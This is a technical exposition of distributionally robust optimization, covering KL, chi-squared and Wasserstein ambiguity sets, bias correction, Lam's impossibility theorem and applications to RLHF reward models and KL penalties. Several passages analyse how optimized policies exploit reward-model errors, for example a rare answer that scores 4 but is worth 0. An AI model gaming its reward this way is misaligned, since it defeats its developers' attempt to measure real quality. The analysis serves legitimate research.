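For a ball of distributions, the analyst needs a radius large enough to reach P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume N independent observations and a distribution whose tails decay exponentially. In more than two dimensions, and for ε up to 1, a result from probability theory then gives

probability that P is at least ε away from the data ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^m)

where m is the dimension of Z, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails. Setting the right-hand side equal to a and solving for ε gives the radius:

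ε = (ln(c₁/a) / (c₂N))^(1/m)

By this formula, a higher confidence level requires only a slightly larger radius. In ten dimensions, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence enlarges the radius by at most 9%. Halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data, as does halving the error of the estimate itself.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula in practice because its constants make the radius too large, it ignores what the data look like, and the bound can hold even when P lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or resampling. That is sensible, but the short proof no longer applies to a radius chosen this way.

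As N grows, the radius can shrink to zero, and the robust value then approaches the true value of the best option. This requires that payoffs fall at most linearly with distance in Z. Suppose Z is always 0 and the payoff is −Z². At radius ε, an adversary can move probability ε/ρ to a distance ρ, which lowers the average payoff by ερ. Since ρ can be arbitrarily large, the worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.

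### Balls that miss the truth

A ball gives a valid bound if, for each option, it contains some distribution under which the option does no better than under P. The ball doesn't have to contain P itself. An option's average payoff is a single number, which is much easier to estimate than a whole distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report that if P is continuous and the payoffs vary smoothly from option to option, a Wasserstein radius of order √(ln m / N) can be enough. With m = 10 dimensions and N = 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, that radius is 0.015, while the radius needed to contain P, of order N^(−1/10), is 0.40.

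Divergence balls depend on this kind of argument when outcomes are continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that every distribution in a KL ball around the data assigns positive probability to the exact points observed. A continuous distribution assigns those points zero probability, so the ball contains it with probability zero.

Statisticians set the radius of such balls by *empirical likelihood*, a method of judging a possible mean by how far one must reweight the observations to produce it. For a chi-squared ball of small radius η, the worst-case value of an option is its sample mean minus √η times its sample standard deviation. (Option A, which paid 4 or 8, had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so a radius of 0.25 gave a score of 5.) Setting η = 2.71/N therefore reproduces the ordinary 95% bound for one option. In the independent example above, covering three options takes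 a radius of about 4.5/N, and covering a hundred takes 10.8/N. With these radii, the margin subtracted from the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the radius of a Wasserstein ball that had to contain the joint distribution of the hundred payoffs would take 2¹⁰⁰ times the data.

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) survey this work in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* and credit it largely to Lam and to Duchi and colleagues. They note that, unlike the covering approach, it requires a set of options that is not too complex. If the set is too complex, some option will fit the noise in almost any sample.

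They also prove that a score that never falls below the worst observed payoff, such as the score from these balls, cannot make the chance of a broken promise decay exponentially for every possible P. For example, suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 otherwise, so it is worth about −1. In a sample of 1,000 observations, there is a 37% chance that every observation is 1, and a chi-squared ball of any radius then gives the option a score of 1.

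### The least conservative prediction

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) derive the ball from the guarantee. They define *disappointment* as the probability that an option's true value is lower than predicted. For the plain sample average of a fixed option, this probability tends to ½ as the sample size N grows. They require it to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN), whatever the true distribution, and look for the rule with the highest promised value under this constraint.

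When Z has finitely many possible outcomes, there is exactly one such rule. If pᵢ is the observed frequency of outcome i, it predicts the worst-case value over all distributions q with

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ r

Van Parys and colleagues derived DRO without assuming that the rule would take a worst case. They allowed the rule to be any continuous function of the observed frequencies.

This follows from how often misleading samples occur. If the truth is q, the chance of observing frequencies close to p is roughly e^(−ND), where D is the divergence on the left-hand side above. Suppose that, when the observed frequencies are p, a rule promises more than the option is worth under some q with D below r. If that q is the truth, samples close to p lead to disappointment with probability about e^(−ND), which is more than the permitted e^(−rN). So no valid rule can promise more than the worst case over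 the ball. Promising exactly that much is safe, because distributions outside the ball produce p too rarely to matter.

This is the KL divergence with p and q exchanged. Unlike the usual version, it allows for outcomes that are missing from the data. For option A with a radius of 0.144, the worst-case value is 5 if 4 and 8 are the only possible payoffs. If a payoff of 0 is possible but has never occurred, the worst-case distribution gives it a probability of 8%, and the value drops to 4.90.

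The radius r is also unusual because it does not shrink as data accumulate. Van Parys and colleagues show that the margin is roughly proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the payoffs. With r = 0.01, it is about 0.14 standard deviations. At 1,000 observations, the chance of disappointment is then roughly e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. At a million observations, that chance is practically zero, but the margin is still 0.14 standard deviations, whereas an ordinary 95% margin for one option would be 0.0016. The rule is optimal for a requirement that few people with plenty of data would impose. It is also optimal only as a forecast, and the result does not establish whether the chosen option is any better.

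*A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2020) extends the result to other data-generating processes. The best rule is again a form of DRO, but the shape of the ambiguity set depends on the process.

### Smoothing for continuous outcomes

The restriction to finitely many outcomes is important. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which Z is uniform between −1 and 1, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and payoffs vary continuously with both. The rule's promised value then exceeds the true value of its chosen option with probability 1, for any radius below 0.69. The options are so varied that some option does very well at whatever points are sampled. The guarantee still holds for any one option fixed in advance, so the failure comes entirely from using the sample to choose the option.

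They restore the guarantee by smoothing the ball. The adversary may first move the observations by up to ε, in Wasserstein distance or a similar measure, and then choose any distribution within a divergence of r from the result. The guarantee then holds for all options at once, however complex the set of options. As ε shrinks to zero, the prediction approaches that of the unsmoothed rule, and no valid rule can predict a higher value than the unsmoothed rule does.

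The guarantee still weakens as the dimension of Z grows. For one version of the smoothing, Liu and colleagues bound the probability of failure by (8/ε)^C × e^(−rN), where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. If Z lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, then C is 10, and with 1,000 observations a radius r of 0.047 is enough for 95% confidence. If Z lies in a ten-dimensional unit cube, C is more than four trillion, and for any ordinary r the bound is uninformative until the analyst has trillions of observations.

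### Estimating the bias instead

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, estimate the average optimism and subtract it, with no attempt at a worst case. Suppose that a decision x is a list of numbers, free of constraints, which the analyst sets to maximize the average payoff in n observations. Then

average optimism ≈ trace(H⁻¹J) / n

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. J is the covariance matrix of the gradient of u(x, Z) at the best x, and it measures how strongly single observations pull on the decision. H is the curvature of the expected payoff at that point. The flatter the expected payoff, the further the noise can pull the decision away from the best one.

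For example, suppose that an analyst must predict 40 independent normal quantities, each with variance 1, and the payoff is minus the sum of squared errors. The best prediction is the true means, which have an expected payoff of −40. With 100 observations, the analyst predicts the sample means. H and J are diagonal, with entries of 2 and 4, so the trace is 80 and the formula gives an optimism of 0.8. Direct calculation gives the same optimism, since the sample means score −39.6 on average in the data and −40.4 on new data. Half of the optimism is regret, because the true means would have scored −40 on average on new data.

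A 95% lower bound must also allow for random variation in the score, which has a standard deviation of about 0.89 here. This means subtracting about 0.8 + 1.64 × 0.89, or 2.3, which is roughly three times the 0.8 needed to remove the bias alone.

Iyengar and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. Computing it takes only one round of optimization, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation takes n. It also works on decisions that DRO has already made. In a test with 40-dimensional portfolios and 100 observations, they used it to choose the radius of a chi-squared ball. The estimate tracked true performance closely enough to find the best radius, while the uncorrected average was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation too pessimistic. The best radius was smaller than the one needed for a 95% bound on even a single fixed option,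 so a radius that gives good decisions may be too small to make the promised value a reliable bound.

The criterion requires that the expected payoff curve around the best decision, which rules out linear problems, and that the decision respond smoothly to the data. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a list violates the second condition, because a tiny change in one score can change which answer is picked. Iyengar and colleagues handle linear problems by adding an entropy term that smooths the choice. The KL penalty in RLHF is a term of this kind, so the criterion might be easier to adapt to RLHF than to best-of-n sampling. Even where it applies, the criterion corrects optimism only on average and does not protect against an unlucky sample.

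### Errors outside the ball

All these results assume that the data come from the process that determines the true values. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, distinguish sampling error from noise, which shifts every observation slightly, and corruption, which makes a small share of observations worthless. More data cannot fix noise or corruption, and the KL ball handles only sampling error. If noise shifts every outcome even slightly, the recorded and true distributions may have no outcomes in common, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite.

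Their "holistic" ambiguity set allows a share α of the observations to be corrupted arbitrarily and the rest to be off by a bounded amount, and it covers sampling error with a KL ball of radius r. If the analyst's limits on noise and corruption are right, the probability that at least one option turns out worse than promised again falls like e^(−rN).

Without sampling error, the score is the mean payoff after the adversary replaces the highest share α of the payoffs with the worst possible payoff and lowers the rest by the maximum noise. Suppose an option's ten recorded payoffs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.5, and that α is 10%, the maximum noise is 0.5, and the worst possible payoff is 0. The 10 becomes 0, the other nine payoffs drop by 0.5 each, and the score is 4.05. If the worst possible payoff were −100, the score would be −5.95, so an assumption about an outcome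 nobody has observed can affect the score more than all ten observations.

The analyst must also supply α and the size of the noise. Choosing these values is the hard part for a learned reward, because the errors that matter most may not be confined to a small share of the data. If raters like a confident tone, for example, that preference can affect most of their comparisons.

Suppose such a preference makes the estimated value of one kind of answer 0.3 too high, on top of sampling noise with standard deviation 1/√N. With the usual 95% margin of 1.64/√N, the bound fails 24% of the time for 10 observations, 91% for 100, and almost always for 1,000. More data makes the guarantee less reliable because the ball shrinks around a biased estimate. Adding 0.3 to the margin would restore the guarantee, but further comparisons from the same raters cannot be used to estimate that constant.

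## Theorems that equate robustness with a penalty

For small ambiguity sets, an option's worst-case value is roughly its estimated mean minus a penalty, and for some sets exactly that. The form of the penalty determines which options DRO penalizes most, and therefore when DRO changes the choice. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) treats DRO and penalized optimization as one family of methods, in which setting the tuning parameter to zero recovers the nominal choice.

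### Divergence balls and the standard deviation

Suppose an option has possible payoffs uᵢ with estimated probabilities pᵢ, and that the payoffs have mean m and standard deviation s. An adversary changes each probability from pᵢ to pᵢ(1 + tᵢ), where the tᵢ are small and Σ pᵢtᵢ = 0, so that the probabilities still sum to one. The mean payoff then changes by

Σ pᵢ tᵢ (uᵢ − m)

and the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is about ½ Σ pᵢtᵢ². (To see this, put qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + tᵢ) into the definition and use ln(1 + t) ≈ t − t²/2.) In a KL ball of radius L, Σ pᵢtᵢ² can therefore be at most about 2L. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean can then fall by at most √(2L) × s. The adversary achieves this by making each tᵢ proportional to m − uᵢ, which moves probability from good payoffs to bad ones. So

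worst-case value ≈ m − √(2L) × s

Option A, which paid 4 or 8 with equal probability, has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. At a radius of 0.131, the formula gives 4.98, and the exact worst case is 5. At a radius of 1, the formula gives 3.17, which is too low because the worst case in a KL ball never drops below 4.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use a version in which the adversary has no fixed limit but pays a price of 1/δ for each unit of divergence. For the KL divergence, their expansion is

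minimum over Q of E_Q[u] + KL(Q, P₀)/δ ≈ m − (δ/2) × s²

The penalty is now proportional to the variance. To recover the result for a ball of radius L, we maximize m − δs²/2 − L/δ over δ. The maximum occurs at δ = √(2L)/s and is again m − √(2L) × s. The two versions can still rank options differently, because doubling an option's standard deviation doubles its penalty when the radius is fixed but quadruples it when δ is fixed.

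Gotoh and colleagues explain the penalty intuitively. If an option's rewards are widely spread, a small error in the probability of an extreme outcome can change the option's mean reward a lot.

### Wasserstein balls and the steepest slope

The *Lipschitz constant* of a payoff function is its steepest slope, the most that the payoff can change per unit of change in Z. If this constant is K, then moving probability by an average distance of ε can lower the mean payoff by at most εK. For a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, therefore,

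worst-case value ≥ m − ε × K

Kuhn and colleagues show that the two sides are equal when the ball is centred on the observed data, Z can take any value, and the payoff is concave, meaning that it never falls less steeply as Z moves further in a bad direction. The adversary can then move a tiny amount of probability very far, to where the payoff falls most steeply.

For example, suppose the only observation is Z = 0, and the payoff is 0 until Z reaches 1, after which it falls by one point per unit. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move a probability of 1/1,000 to Z = 500, where the payoff is −499, and the mean drops to −0.499. By moving less probability further, the adversary can bring the mean arbitrarily close to −0.5. If Z can't exceed 2, the worst the adversary can do is move a probability of 0.25 to Z = 2, which lowers the mean to only −0.25.

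These conditions are unlikely to hold for a neural network that scores text. Its scores are not a concave function of its inputs, and real text does not produce every possible input. The Lipschitz penalty is then only a bound, and it may be much too pessimistic. Kuhn and colleagues show that even finding the steepest slope is NP-hard for some quite simple functions.

### Which options lose most

If all options are equally sensitive to Z, the Wasserstein penalty is the same for each and doesn't change which one is chosen. This is why options A and B each lost one point.

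Suppose Z averages 10 in the data, one contract pays Z, and another pays 3Z − 18. Their nominal values are 10 and 12, and their slopes are 1 and 3. The worst-case values are therefore 10 − ε and 12 − 3ε, so DRO switches to the first contract once ε exceeds 1. The heavier penalty on the second contract is reasonable because any error in the estimated mean of Z affects it three times as much. But if the two contracts depended on different quantities, one measured a thousand times and the other five times, the slopes would not reflect the difference in sample size.

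The divergence penalty has a similar weakness. The error in an option's estimated mean is about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its outcomes and n is the number of observations. With one KL radius for all options, DRO penalizes the spread in outcomes but does not account for n.

Suppose answer H has ratings from 10,000 people who disagree strongly with each other, and answer J has ratings from 10 people who mostly agree.

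| Answer | Ratings (n) | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean | Score with radius 0.02 for both | Score with radius 1.34/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 4.20 | 4.93 |
| J | 10 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 4.60 | 4.28 |

With a common radius, DRO picks J over H because people disagree about H. It does so even though the analyst knows H's average rating very precisely and the standard error of J's mean is eight times as large. Someone who dislikes controversial answers might want this, but it does not correct for errors in the estimates.

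The last column gives each option its own radius, L = z²/2n. Substituting this into the formula gives

worst-case value ≈ m − z × s/√n

which is an ordinary lower confidence bound. With z = 1.64, the radius is 1.34/n, and the bound is about the same as the one from a chi-squared ball of radius 2.71/n. Answer H now wins.

A common radius is enough when we evaluate every option on the same observations. For example, a shop can test every order quantity against the same record of past demand. All the options then have the same sample size n, so the standard error of each option's mean payoff is proportional to the spread of its payoffs. A reward model's training data rarely cover all possible answers this evenly.

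### Where robustness produces shrinkage

DRO can shrink estimates during model fitting, before anyone chooses between options. The clearest case is linear regression, which predicts an output y from inputs x as a weighted sum w·x.

Suppose an adversary may move the inputs but not the outputs, and that the root mean square of the distances moved is at most ε. Moving one input by d changes its prediction error by w·d. This is at most the length of d times ‖w‖, a measure of the size of the weights that depends on how one measures distance between inputs. The root mean square of a sum is never more than the sum of the root mean squares, so the prediction error can rise to at most

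root-mean-square error in the data + ε × ‖w‖

The adversary reaches this limit by moving each input in proportion to its current error. Robust regression therefore amounts to ordinary regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy worked this out, and Kuhn and colleagues describe it in their tutorial. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature, ‖w‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The method is then a version of the lasso, a standard technique that sets weak weights to zero.

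This kind of shrinkage can improve a choice. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and ordinary regression gives them weights of 1.0 and 0.3. If the remaining prediction error has variance 1, a radius of about 0.19 lowers both weights by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0.1. The estimated reward of an option with one unit of the first feature and none of the second drops from 1.0 to 0.8. The estimate for an option with four units of the second feature and none of the first drops from 1.2 to 0.4, so it no longer ranks first. It ranked first before only because it had an extreme amount of a feature with weak support in the data. Answers that exploit a reward model often rank first for the same reason.

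The result also holds for simple reward models. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference in features between two answers. The logistic loss is convex and has a maximum slope of 1, so when the feature differences can take any value, the Lipschitz formula is exact and the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ε × ‖w‖. This equivalence assumes that the adversary cannot change the raters' marks, so the penalty on the weights protects against errors in the features but not against raters who make mistakes or share a bias.

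Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, found another case of shrinkage. They estimate the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix, for several normally distributed quantities. Many portfolio calculations use this matrix as an input. In a small sample, the largest sample variances tend to be too high and the smallest too low. When there are more quantities than observations, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Nguyen and colleagues choose the estimate with the best worst-case fit over all normal distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted one.

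The solution, called the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator, shrinks all the precisions toward zero, preserving their order but reducing the ratios between them. Suppose two uncorrelated quantities have sample variances of 4 and 0.25, and so precisions of 0.25 and 4. With a radius of 0.5, the estimator lowers the precisions to 0.21 and 1.09, which reduces the ratio between them from 16 to about 5. An investor looking for safe assets would be drawn to the lowest sample variance, which is also the most likely to be too low, so the estimator makes the largest correction where selection would do the most harm.

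However, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the same calculation leaves the estimated mean equal to the sample mean, whatever the radius. It therefore does not reduce the optimizer's curse when the analyst ranks options by their estimated means. Kuhn and colleagues also report that the radius with the lowest loss on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. The radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. Here again, the radius that gives the best estimates is smaller than the one that gives a reliable bound.

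None of these shrunken estimates is a posterior mean. With a normal prior and equal noise, taking the posterior mean shrinks every estimate's distance from the prior mean by the same factor. The lasso penalty in the example instead reduces the size of every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. It pulls toward zero even when zero is not a plausible prior mean. The radius sets the strength of the pull, regardless of how much the true values differ. An analyst could choose a radius that imitates a particular prior, but would need to know the prior. The argument that posterior means cause no disappointment on average therefore does not apply to robust estimates.

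### An effective reward for uncertain reward models

A reward model's single score doesn't show how uncertain that score is. One way to measure the uncertainty is to train several reward models, an *ensemble*, and see how much their scores differ. Developers have combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three methods from one formula.

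Let p be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, with mean μ and variance σ². An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q and pays a price of β per unit of KL divergence. (This β has nothing to do with the noise parameter in the Bradley-Terry formula.) The *effective reward* is

minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p)

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β), which gives low rewards extra weight. Writing out the definitions shows that, for every Q,

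E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p) = β × KL(Q, Q*) − β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. So

effective reward = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is normal, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), with the same penalty as the expansion by Gotoh and colleagues when δ = 1/β. As β grows, the adversary is penalized more heavily for diverging from p, so the effective reward approaches the average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put almost all the weight on the lowest score in the ensemble, and the effective reward approaches that score.

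Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score an answer 5 and the other two score it 1. The scores have a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 2.56.

| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −8.60 |

The normal approximation works well at β = 10 but fails at β = 0.1, where it gives a value far below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can produce such a value. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, which contain too little information about the shape of p. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

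Here σ² represents uncertainty about the reward, whereas s² in the rating example measured disagreement among people. The penalty therefore targets the right kind of error, provided the ensemble's disagreement tracks its mistakes. If all ten models overrate confident answers by the same amount, σ² and the correction are both zero.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to λ, the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, although they point out that the two have different roles and need not be equal. With this choice, a developer who lowers λ to optimize the policy harder also strengthens the adversary. Some link makes sense, since harder optimization exploits errors in the reward estimate more. But the derivation does not establish that the adversary should strengthen at this rate, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty is already five times the variance.

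If p is a correct posterior distribution, the posterior mean μ already includes the right amount of shrinkage, and the variance penalty adds extra caution. Options F and G from the Bayesian calculations had posterior means of −0.50 and −0.64 and posterior variances of 0.5 and 0.2. For any β below about 1.07, G has the higher effective reward even though F has the higher posterior mean, so maximizing effective reward leads to the same mistake as the simpler pessimistic rule.

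### Why a Bayesian version raises the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward that *increases* with uncertainty:

β ln E_p[exp(r/β)]

For a normal distribution, this is μ + σ²/(2β). They call this version Bayesian, which may seem odd, since the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse lowers high estimates.

The increase comes from a particular assumption about the likelihood. The derivation adds an imaginary event, "this answer is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) for an answer with reward r. It then finds the policy by conditioning on that event, with the reference policy as the prior. When the reward is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/β) over p. The exponential function curves upward, so possible high rewards raise this average more than equally likely low rewards reduce it. (Strictly, a probability can't exceed 1, so the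 rewards must have an upper limit. A normal distribution has none, and Hahami and colleagues call the interpretation informal in that case.)

For the ensemble above, this formula gives 4.78 at β = 1. Suppose all ten models score another answer 4.5. The second answer has the higher average, 4.5 against 4.2, but the optimistic formula ranks the first answer higher because the models disagree about it.

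Ordinary shrinkage involves no such event and averages r itself, given the data. The usual RLHF objective is also linear in the reward, so averaging it over p replaces r with μ and adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Treating success as already observed produces the bonus, and assuming an adversary produces the penalty.

### The KL penalty as protection against an adversary

RLHF with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty can already be interpreted as robust optimization. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a policy trained with a concave objective, such as average reward minus a convex penalty, is also optimal for a reward function that an adversary has chosen to make rewards low. The adversary is penalized for changing the original rewards, and the penalty on the policy determines how heavily.

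Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes the adversary can make. Let π₀ be the reference policy, and let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary takes off the score of answer y. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/λ) ≤ 1

For all such changes, a policy π earns an average score of at least

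average original score − λ × KL(π, π₀)

RLHF maximizes this quantity, so the RLHF objective is itself a worst-case value. The proof substitutes π for Q, π₀ for p, and −Δ for r in the identity for the effective reward. The most harmful change is Δ(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which subtracts the most reward from the answers whose probability training has increased by the largest factor.

In the earlier example of two equally probable answers with scores of 1 and 0, the best policy at λ = 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time. The adversary lowers the first score by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 0.62 and favouring either answer would not raise the policy's score. The policy's average original score is 0.73, and its guaranteed score is 0.62.

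The same policy can have different adversaries, depending on how one writes the penalty. Many developers of reinforcement learning systems reward a policy for its *entropy*, or randomness. When the reference policy is uniform, this entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty only by a constant, so it produces the same 73% policy. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the adversary can make a different set of changes to the scores. In this example, the "worst-case" change under the entropy version raises both scores to 1.31. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore prefer the divergence version for analysing robustness.

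In either version, the adversary's options depend only on the policy, the reference policy and λ, not on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, how much an ensemble's members disagree, or which answers raters tend to misjudge. The adversary faces the same limits on two answers with the same probability under π₀, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none.

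The limit is also quite small for rare answers. The inequality implies that the adversary can lower the score of answer y by at most λ ln(1/π₀(y)). With λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.69 for an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, and 1.38 for one that it gives one time in a million.

Suppose that ordinary answers score 1 and are worth 1, while one strange answer, with a reference probability of one in a million, scores 4 but is worth 0. This 4-point error is far larger than any the adversary could introduce. With λ = 0.1, the optimized policy gives the strange answer almost every time. Its objective, which is supposed to be its worst-case value, is 2.62, but its true value is approximately 0, compared with 1 for the reference policy. To avoid this, the developer would have to raise λ, which would also restrict the policy on prompts where the reward model is accurate, or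 use a penalty that depends on the reward model's uncertainty about each answer.

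## Theorems about the quality of the choice

A robust score can be a reliable lower bound on an option's value without leading to the choice of a better option. Whether DRO also lowers regret depends on how one averages regret over possible situations and how well the data cover the good options.

### A worked example

Suppose a company chooses the scale x of a project. Each unit earns an uncertain return R, and the project costs x²/2, so the payoff is xR − x²/2. If R has mean μ, the best scale is μ, and any other scale x has regret ½(x − μ)².

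The company has n past observations of R, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s. The nominal choice is x = r̄. A chi-squared ball of radius η lowers the average payoff by √η times its standard deviation, which is xs, so DRO chooses r̄ − √η s. If R has a true standard deviation of 1, the average regret is 1/(2n) for the nominal choice and about

½ × (1/n + η)

for DRO, which has the same noise plus a downward shift of √η.

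With η = 2.71/n, the radius that gives a 95% bound for one option, the true value of DRO's choice is at least as high as predicted about 95% of the time, compared with only half the time for the nominal choice. But DRO's average regret is 3.7 times as high. With μ = 1 and 100 observations, the best possible value is 0.5, and the average regret is 0.019 for DRO and 0.005 for the nominal choice.

### Lam's impossibility theorem

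Lam proves that this example is typical of smooth problems with plenty of data. Let λ be the strength of the correction: the radius of a Wasserstein ball, the square root of the radius of a divergence ball, or the coefficient of a penalty. Lam lets λ shrink toward zero as n grows. For a decision that is a single number, the error in the decision is then approximately

Y/√n + λK

where Y is normal noise with mean zero and K measures how strongly the correction pushes the decision. Since the expected payoff is flat at its peak, regret grows with the square of the error:

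regret ≈ (h/2) × (Y/√n + λK)²

where h is the curvature of the expected payoff. The outcome depends on how fast λ shrinks.

- If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the push becomes negligible next to the noise, and DRO has the same regret as the nominal choice to first order.
- If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the push dominates, and DRO's regret becomes arbitrarily many times larger.
- If λ = a/√n, multiplying out the square gives the nominal regret, hY²/(2n), plus ha²K²/(2n), plus haKY/n. The middle term is a certain loss. The last term is a gamble with mean zero, even for someone who knows the nominal regret, because Y and −Y are equally likely and give the same nominal regret.

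In the project example, the ratio of DRO's average regret to that of the nominal choice is 1 + nλ².

| Observations | λ = 1/n | λ = 1/√n | λ = 1/n^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 2 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 2 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 2 | 1,001 |

Lam's theorem covers the whole distribution of regret, not only its average. For any increasing convex function f, the average of f(regret) is at least as high under DRO as under the nominal choice, to first order. A decision-maker who especially dislikes large regrets therefore has no reason to prefer DRO either. The theorem applies to divergence balls, Wasserstein balls and ordinary penalties. Lam also shows that a Bayesian choice performs like the nominal one in the limit, because the data eventually overwhelm the prior.

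The theorem implies that the radii that make promised values reliable also increase regret. A chi-squared radius proportional to 1/n corresponds to λ = a/√n, so the regret it adds is a fixed multiple of the nominal regret at every sample size. A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution adds much more. With ten independent projects, each with a mean return of 1, and 10,000 observations, that radius is about 0.40 (ignoring constants), and DRO's average regret is about 160 times the nominal. The rule that Van Parys and colleagues derived, with its lower bound on the promised value, keeps the radius constant. With r = 0.01, it would lose about 0.01 on a single project however much data the company collected.

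In regularized regression, a small penalty can lower the average squared error, which seems to contradict the theorem. Lam responds that this improvement is only of order 1/n², while regret itself is of order 1/n. The mean-zero random variation that comes with the improvement is also larger, at order 1/n^(3/2). The theorem does not establish whether the correction helps when it leaves the decision unchanged to first order.

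### Where the theorem stops applying

Optimizing a learned reward violates at least three of Lam's assumptions.

The theorem assumes that the dimension of the decision stays fixed as the amount of data grows. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, and the number of comparisons is often far smaller. Lam notes that penalties such as the lasso do help in high-dimensional problems where only a few features matter, and that the equivalent Wasserstein methods share this benefit.

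It also requires the decision to respond smoothly to the data, whereas a small change in the data can change which option on a list scores highest. Lam cites examples by Duchi and Namkoong in which the nominal regret shrinks only as 1/√n and chi-squared DRO improves this to 1/n. To see how a penalty could help, suppose a safe option always has a reward of 0, and a risky one has an average reward of −1/√n with a standard deviation of 1. After n observations, the nominal rule picks the risky option 16% of the time. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors reduces this to 0.4%. If the risky option's average reward is instead +1/√n, the nominal rule fails to pick it 16% of the time and the penalized rule 74%. The improvement depends on the best option having little noise.

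Finally, the observations must come from the distribution that determines the true values. A reward model learns from answers that the reference policy tends to give, but the optimized policy gives different ones. Developers may learn very little about the optimized policy's answers by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

Lam also lists small samples and groups of related problems as settings where other methods can do better. With related problems, the analyst can shrink each solution toward a pooled one, much as a Bayesian shrinks estimates toward a prior mean.

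Lam compares the nominal choice only with modified versions of itself. Yang and Yuan (2026) compare it with every rule that uses the data, in problems where the payoff is linear in the decision (*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*). They let the true distribution lie anywhere in a KL ball of radius proportional to 1/n around a fixed reference distribution, and look for the rule with the lowest worst-case average regret.

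When the data are normal, the nominal choice achieves the best possible rate, but with heavier tails it may not. In one of Yang and Yuan's examples, regret is proportional to the fourth power of the error in the estimates, and extreme observations follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The best rules then have worst-case average regret of order 1/n², but the nominal choice has worst-case average regret of order 1/n, because rare extreme observations dominate its average regret.

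Their remedy is to truncate extreme observations before averaging, then choose the option with the highest average as usual. This improves the estimates without scoring the options by their worst case. In ordinary smooth problems with Laplace tails, the nominal choice still achieves the best rate. Yang and Yuan also describe a 2026 result by Lam and Wang that correct side information can improve decisions to first order if it is relevant to the decision.

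### Small amounts of robustness

Gotoh and colleagues studied the version of DRO in which the adversary pays a price of 1/δ per unit of divergence. For smooth, concave payoffs and small δ, they derive how robustness changes the reward on new data. With the KL divergence, compared with the nominal choice,

change in mean ≈ −cδ²/2 + ρδ/(2n)

change in variance ≈ −2cδ

The constant c is never negative, and it is large when a small change in the decision can reduce the variance a lot. With plenty of data, the term containing ρ is negligible. A small δ therefore reduces the variance in proportion to δ but the mean only in proportion to δ².

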